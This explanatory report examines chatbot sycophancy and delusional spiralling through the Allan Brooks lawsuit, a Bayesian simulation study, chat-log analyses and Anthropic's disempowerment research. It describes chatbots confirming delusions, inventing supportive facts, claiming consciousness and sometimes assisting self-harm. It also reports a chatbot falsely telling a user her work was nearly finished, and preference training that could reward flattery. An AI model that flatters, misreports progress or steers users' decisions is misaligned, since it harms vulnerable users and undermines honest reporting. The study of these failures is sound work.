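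In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. According to Platformer, it also reported that undesired responses in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65 to 80% since August, by its own measure. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health professionals and now routes high-risk conversations to safer models. But the article is mainly about a study that found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, still reinforced delusions.

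OpenAI's figure compares October with August, so it does not show how the newer models compare with GPT-4o, which Brooks used in May. A percentage reduction also gives little indication of how many bad responses remain. Santa Clara University reports Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to The Straits Times' *California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT fuelled delusions*.

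Brooks sued OpenAI and Altman in California in November 2025 (Mach, 2025, *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*). He alleges that they designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic and addictive, cut back safety testing and did not warn users. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. Brooks wants damages and a court order requiring safeguards.

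On 3 February 2026 Brooks's case joined similar ones in a coordinated proceeding, which Tech Justice Law says is in San Francisco Superior Court. His lawyers listed it as active that month, and their case page has no ruling or trial date. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law filed three more suits against OpenAI in the same city. In response to a similar suit in July, OpenAI said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world support.

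The complaint's main argument about cause is that Brooks used ChatGPT safely for nearly two years and became delusional only after OpenAI changed it. The timing fits, but this compares only one person before and after the change, and Brooks also started asking about different things. Someone who asks for a recipe soon finds out whether it works, whereas Brooks had no easy way to discover that a theory of numbers was nonsense. The transcript is strong evidence that ChatGPT encouraged the belief, but much weaker evidence of how much each of ChatGPT's features contributed.

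### How five replies can make a weak idea look strong

A small calculation shows why reassurance can be so persuasive. Suppose someone gives a new theory a 10% chance of being right, which means odds of 1 to 9. A chatbot supports the theory, and the person assumes that such a reply is twice as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the reply doubles the odds. After five such replies the odds are

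(1/9) × 2⁵ = 32/9,

or 32 to 9, and the person's belief is 32/41, about 78%.

If the chatbot would have supported the theory whether or not it was right, its support is not evidence for the theory. Someone who initially gave the theory a 10% chance of being right should still give it 10%, however many supportive replies they receive.

Real chatbots probably fall somewhere between these extremes. If this one supports 95% of correct theories and 90% of wrong ones, a supportive reply multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Five independent replies would then raise the belief from 10% to about 13%. But replies in one conversation are not independent. If the first reply doubles the odds and the other four repeat it, the odds should end at 2 to 9, or 18%.

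The same arithmetic applies to an independent opinion. Suppose an outside reviewer rejects 90% of wrong theories and 20% of right ones. A rejection then multiplies the odds that a theory is right by 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. Someone who had sensibly stayed at 10% would drop to about 2%, but someone whom the chatbot had already brought to 78% would drop only to 44%. To get back to a sensible belief, that person also has to stop counting the five replies as evidence. Gemini's answer may have affected Brooks so strongly because it gave him a reason to do that, by saying that chatbots can generate convincing but false stories.

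### A simulated conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a model of how such beliefs form over a conversation. The simulated user is uncertain about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In the simulation they are safe. The conversation has 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

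1. The user states an opinion, choosing it at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
3. The chatbot reports a fact. When it is being impartial, it picks one of the two at random and reports it correctly. When it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make the fact up.
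4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each rate from 0 to 100%, in steps of 10 percentage points. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer at any point, an outcome they call catastrophic delusional spiralling.

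In the first version, the user believes the chatbot is always impartial. Each reply therefore multiplies or divides her odds on the false answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She reaches 99% certainty of the false answer, or odds of 99 to 1, once replies supporting it outnumber the rest by 12, because 1.5¹² is about 130 and 1.5¹¹ is about 86.

In the model, a user talking to an impartial chatbot becomes certain of the false answer only through very bad luck, with a probability of less than 0.8%. Sycophancy creates a feedback loop. A reply suggesting that vaccines are dangerous makes the user more likely to express that view in the next round, and the chatbot then supports it again. Even a sycophancy rate of 10% significantly increased the number of users who became certain of the false answer. At 100%, half of all users did, because the chatbot's replies no longer depended on the truth and users were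 equally likely to end up on either side.

Chandra and colleagues cite measured rates of 50 to 70% for leading models, but only as a rough guide. The rules of their model imply that about 31% of users would become certain of the false answer at a rate of 50%, and about 40% at 70%.

The researchers also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, to separate the effect of agreeing from the effect of making things up. It misled users too, but less often than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero.

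### A truthful chatbot and a warned user

One possible remedy is to stop the chatbot from saying anything false. It can still choose which of its two true facts to report. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, at least one of the facts will support her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), while a fact picked at random would do so only 40% of the time. By the same method, a truthful chatbot that always flatters would make about 15% of users certain of the false answer, compared with 50% when it can invent facts.

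Another remedy is to warn the user. In this version she knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies but not how often it is sycophantic. She estimates the rate as the conversation goes on, and gives the replies less weight if they agree with her suspiciously often. This made false certainty much rarer, but did not bring it down to the level of an impartial chatbot:

| User | Chatbot | Rates at which sycophancy significantly increased false certainty |
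|---|---|---|
| Unaware of sycophancy | May invent facts | 10% and above |
| Unaware of sycophancy | Truthful | 10% and above |
| Warned | May invent facts | 10% to 50% |
| Warned | Truthful | 20% and above |

The third row has an upper limit because the warned user can detect a chatbot that flatters too often. She then stops learning from it and stays near 50%. A chatbot that flatters only some of the time also gives her real information, so she has reason to keep listening.

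In the last row, the truthful chatbot misled the warned user more often than the one that could invent facts. The researchers suspect that selective truths leave fewer statistical signs of sycophancy. The two remedies together still led to less false certainty than truthfulness alone.

Like the warned user in the simulation, Brooks was suspicious of the chatbot. He suspected that ChatGPT might be stuck in a role play, but he tested this by asking ChatGPT. The simulated user never asks the chatbot whether it is flattering her, and instead infers this from how well its replies match her opinions.

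### What the simulation leaves out

The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title fits the warned user better than the unaware one. The unaware user calculates perfectly but starts from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial, so her error is unsurprising. The results for the warned user are more informative, and her risk was much smaller.

Chandra and colleagues argue that people can't be expected to resist a sycophantic chatbot better than an ideal reasoner would. That argument holds only for people who learn about a question from the chatbot alone, because the simulated user cannot ask a doctor, do an experiment or open another chatbot. Brooks had all these options, and one of them ended his belief. The model also leaves out other people, who can reinforce a belief, as Brooks's friends did.

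A starting belief of 50% is also very high for a claim like his. Chandra and colleagues report that a lower starting belief in the false answer reduces false certainty in every case, but does not change which chatbots do more harm. For someone who starts at 10%, supportive replies must outnumber the rest by 17 instead of 12 to produce the same certainty. That difference offers little protection in a conversation of more than 5,000 exchanges.

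The count includes every user who reaches 99% certainty, even one who later changes her mind, so it measures how often people would reach a dangerous level of confidence but not how long they would stay there. The model also leaves out lost sleep, cannabis, excitement about possible wealth and fear of surveillance, any of which could have made Brooks worse at weighing evidence. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only how beliefs form, not symptoms such as spending excessive time with a chatbot or withdrawing from other people.

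The simulations had no human participants. They show that agreement alone could be enough to produce a false belief, so there is no need to assume that Brooks was ill or foolish, but they cannot show how much of his belief arose this way. An experiment could come closer to measuring this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that favours their opinions or one that picks facts impartially, then offering half of each group an independent second opinion.

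## What chat transcripts show about severe and ordinary use

Allan Brooks's transcript shows how one false belief grew, but not how common such cases are. Brooks later helped researchers find other people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The resulting study covers 19 people. Another study, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, covers 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

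*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. The participants had answered a survey about harm from chatbots or had come through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, the model Brooks used. For the 11 people whose messages had dates, the time from first message to last ranged from 346 to 1,006 days, which can include long stretches before or after the trouble.

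Nine of the 19 people developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about travelling faster than light, and nine had long discussions about whether the AI was conscious. One began by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers wrote 28 labels for things that users and chatbots do, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each label fitted each message, with the three messages before it as context.

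To check Gemini's labels, three researchers judged each of 560 messages. Gemini agreed with their majority 77.9% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.566 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.613 on a similar measure.

Nearly all of Gemini's errors were false alarms. It missed only 8 of the 191 matches that the researchers found, but it flagged 116 messages that they rejected. Half of the test messages were ones that Gemini had already flagged. Among the other 280, chosen at random, the researchers found 25 matches and Gemini flagged 49. Percentages based on its labels could therefore be about twice as high as they should be on average, although accuracy varied a lot between labels. Two researchers checked every message that Gemini flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts and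 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of chatbot messages according to the paper's introduction, or more than 70% according to the caption of its chart. Both figures overstate how often the chatbots flattered people, because one of the six markers is restating what the user has said. Chatbots did this in 36.3% of their messages, and it can be a harmless way to confirm understanding. More worryingly, they attributed great significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of messages.

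On average, conversations continued more than twice as long after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued over 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot claimed to be conscious.

This result doesn't establish that affection keeps people talking, because the calculation compares messages at the same relative point in a conversation. At the halfway point, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left, while one of 100 messages has 50. The result therefore mostly shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations. People who are already attached to a chatbot may talk to it for longer and also tell it that they love it.

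### What a selected sample cannot show

Moore and colleagues can't estimate how common such harm is, because they don't know how many chatbot users their 19 volunteers represent. They also left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, which is why delusions appear in all 19 cases.

The sample can't be used to identify causes either, because it includes nobody who used chatbots heavily and came to no harm. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was conscious or had emotions. This figure, like Adler's classifier figures, is hard to interpret without logs from unharmed people.

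The comparison logs would have to be equally long because almost any behaviour is more likely to appear in a longer log. The median participant's log had about 12,000 messages, roughly half of them from the chatbot. Even if Gemini wrongly applied a label to only one in 1,000 of the chatbot's messages, a log of that length would contain about six such errors. Two people supplied nearly half of all the messages, so the collection's totals depend heavily on them.

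The logs are much better evidence that safeguards can fail, because a serious failure is evident without a comparison group. After messages expressing suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%.

### A week of ordinary conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

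Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job. Claude might give them a false idea of how well they would suit other work. It might lead them to put a job title above the creative fulfilment they actually care about. Or it might write a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, and they might send the letter unchanged.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they do next, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation is the kind that could lead to disempowerment. A high rating does not mean harm occurred.

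One Claude model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. These are the approximate rates:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

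A severe rating for beliefs means that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. For values, it means that the user systematically left moral judgements to Claude, and for actions, that the user handed over many decisions in different areas of life. Handing over decisions this widely is hard to see in one conversation, which may be why distorted actions are the most common type at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level.

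The severe rates are less certain than they look. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this measure counts a moderate rating as agreeing with a severe one. If one in ten of the conversations rated moderate for beliefs were really severe, the severe rate for beliefs would rise by about half.

Severe cases are a small share of conversations, but on a large service they can still be numerous. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

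Some transcripts also contained signs that a distortion had happened. In about one conversation in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in about one in 5,600, the user appeared to have acted against their own values. In the second group, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. The true rates may be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never mention it to Claude.

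To protect privacy, the researchers used a tool that groups similar conversations and has Claude describe each group, rather than reading these conversations themselves. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that such descriptions are interpretations and sometimes assume the worst. The problem is greatest when researchers require Claude to find a fault in every conversation. Sharma and colleagues allowed a rating of "none", which avoided this, so the warning applies more to their vivid descriptions of users than to their rates.

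### Where the risk is higher

Rates varied widely by topic. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did roughly 5% of those on health or on society and culture. In software development, which came up in roughly 40% of conversations, the rate was below 1%.

That low rate does not show that developers keep their skills. Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By this definition, a sailor with GPS who forgets how to steer by the stars is not disempowered, and a developer who can no longer debug without an agent might not be either.

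The researchers also rated four amplifying factors, which are not disempowering in themselves but might make it more likely:

| Factor | What a severe case looks like | Severe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user says they don't know who they are without the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user says they can't get through the day without it | 1 in 2,500 |
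| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master or divine being | 1 in 3,900 |

The more severe a factor was, the more often the researchers found disempowerment potential and signs of actual distortion. But the same Claude model rated the factors and the disempowerment from the same transcript, and their definitions overlap. Someone who asks Claude what to do before every decision would score highly on dependency and on distorted actions for the same reason. Vulnerable people may also talk more about relationships and health, where the rates are higher anyway.

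### More cases over time, with several possible reasons

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

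The rise followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May. But it happened over several months, so the new models alone are unlikely to explain it. People also talked more about high-risk topics, although the rate rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

Better models could even have raised the rate without causing any extra cases. Suppose people rate 1,000 conversations in a month. In 300 of them, people are complaining about basic errors, and 20 of the others are potentially disempowering, which is a rate of 2%. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, people rate only 800 conversations, and the same 20 are now 2.5% of the total.

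### How user approval could reward the problem

People gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Approval was below average when the transcript suggested that they had gone on to act or judge against their own values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This makes sense, since people may regret a message they sent but have no reason to regret a belief they still think is true.

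These ratings matter because developers use human preferences to train chatbots. In a common method, people compare replies, and a second AI, called a preference model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. If people prefer replies that say their partner is clearly in the wrong, the chatbot can learn to give more of them, even if nobody intends this. A rating given at the end of a conversation also can't reflect what happens a month later.

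Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models had this fault. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer.

To see why this is informative, suppose that 30% of the answers to a prompt are disempowering and the preference model chooses from eight. If it always favoured disempowering answers, it would pick one 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). If it always avoided them, it would pick one less than 0.01% of the time (0.3⁸). If its choice were unrelated to whether an answer was disempowering, it would pick a disempowering one 30% of the time, however many answers it could choose from.

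Using the preference model to choose from more answers did not clearly raise or lower the share of chosen answers that were disempowering. Training with this model should therefore not make the problem much worse, but it would not remove it. The test covered only one preference model and used artificial prompts. The higher approval ratings are also only indirect evidence of what people prefer, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

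### What single conversations leave out

The study's rate of one severe case of belief distortion in 1,300 conversations does not show how many people are affected. If everyone had ten conversations a week, or 520 a year, that rate would average 0.4 cases per person per year. If the cases fell on people at random, about a third of users would have at least one in a year. The same rate would also result if fewer than 1% of users had a case every week and nobody else had any.

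It could also miss gradual change. Someone who asks Claude every morning whether to send an email might get a mild rating each time, even if after a year they no longer send anything without asking.

Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with potential to distort beliefs usually escalated, as users built on each confirmation they received. Those with potential to distort values or actions mostly stayed stable. But an escalation over 50 messages may take only an hour, and the researchers did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use its tool on about 250,000 conversations each, but each study drew its own random sample, so they could not follow individual people either.

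### Daily users who feel more capable

Between April and June 2025, Beacock, Xu and colleagues interviewed 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore about their use of AI over longer periods (*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, 2026). They aimed to recruit people who used a chatbot every day. Participants kept video diaries and gave two-hour interviews at home or at work, and 12 gave a second interview.

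Participants most often reported that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives. A father in Singapore had known nothing about support services for his autistic son but could now test whether the clinicians were worth their fees. A woman there credited AI with helping her speak up at work and earn more.

People kept using chatbots that had made mistakes. A business owner in New York relied on a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished. The chatbot failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her far more in other ways, including in leaving a religious cult.

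An American medical student said that a wrong figure in some investment advice could not break his trust, because he had never had any. His case shows that people can rely on an AI without trusting it. Beacock and colleagues suggest that people like him judge the AI less by its reliability than by whether they feel more capable when they use it. This could make mistaken reliance hard to correct, since errors that would lower trust may not change that feeling.

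People with unstable lives and little support tended to report the greatest gains and used AI for more sensitive matters. Sharma and colleagues would probably rate many of them as vulnerable. A conversation can therefore look risky in a transcript but feel vital to the person having it, and neither the transcript nor the person's impression is enough to establish whether it helped.

Many participants also worried about their own abilities. One man caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. A woman who took longer lunches thanks to AI feared she would rely on it too much.

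The researchers recorded how capable people felt, not what they could do, and they acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. Because they chose daily users, they also left out most people who had tried AI and given up. Google funded the study and employs several of its authors. The study is still good evidence that many heavy users of AI can explain their reasons for using it and see some of the risks.

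### Young adults who call themselves dependent

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, used a written questionnaire to ask 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 to describe dependence on AI. All used a chatbot at least once a week, and 74, about a quarter, agreed that they felt dependent. The researchers recruited through Prolific and a newsletter for interns, so the figure does not apply to young adults in general.

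Participants associated dependence with constant use, wanting to save time, and handing over learning, decisions or emotional problems to a chatbot. One programmer had moved from writing code to reviewing it and felt their coding skills fading. Another participant knew they could learn new things without a chatbot, but found it much more intimidating to try.

Existing questionnaires would have missed most of the participants who felt dependent on AI. The typical one disagreed with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots". Many of the questionnaires are based on addiction research and measure distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Someone who can no longer start an essay without AI may feel no distress as long as the chatbot works.

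The dependent group typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the groups, although some US states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours. The researchers counted only large differences, so session length may still have some effect.

Frequent short use is also the hardest pattern to detect by studying single conversations. A student who asks a chatbot 15 small questions a day could feel dependent even if Sharma and colleagues would not flag any of the conversations.

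The accounts do not show that anyone's abilities declined. Participants answered once, nobody tested them, and some described never learning a subject because AI did their coursework. People who already doubted themselves may also have been more likely to use AI often and to call themselves dependent.

### What developers say their models should do

Most people who received a script for a difficult message had asked for one. Anthropic concludes that the problem arises when people voluntarily give up their judgement and Claude obliges instead of redirecting them. But redirecting everyone would frustrate people who just want an email written. A useful rule would have to identify which help people will later regret.

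Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often use such documents to generate training data, so the wording can influence what a chatbot does.

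The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) set three goals: to release, in stages, models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI has since revised the document.

Goals this broad do not determine what a chatbot should do when someone asks for a message to an ex-partner. Empowering the user could mean writing it at once, or first asking what they want to say. The people who regretted sending Claude's drafts are the difficult cases, because they gave clear instructions that did not match what they valued, and it is hard to recognise which users would welcome being asked first.

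It is also difficult to measure whether a model lets people make their own judgements. In the test of Anthropic's preference model, another Claude model judged which replies were disempowering. It sometimes judged two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained on those verdicts could learn to add the phrase while still making the decision for the user.

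Sharma and colleagues suggest that chatbots check in with users from time to time and be trained on how people fare in the long run. Both would require looking beyond a single exchange, but Anthropic says its safeguards mainly operate within one.
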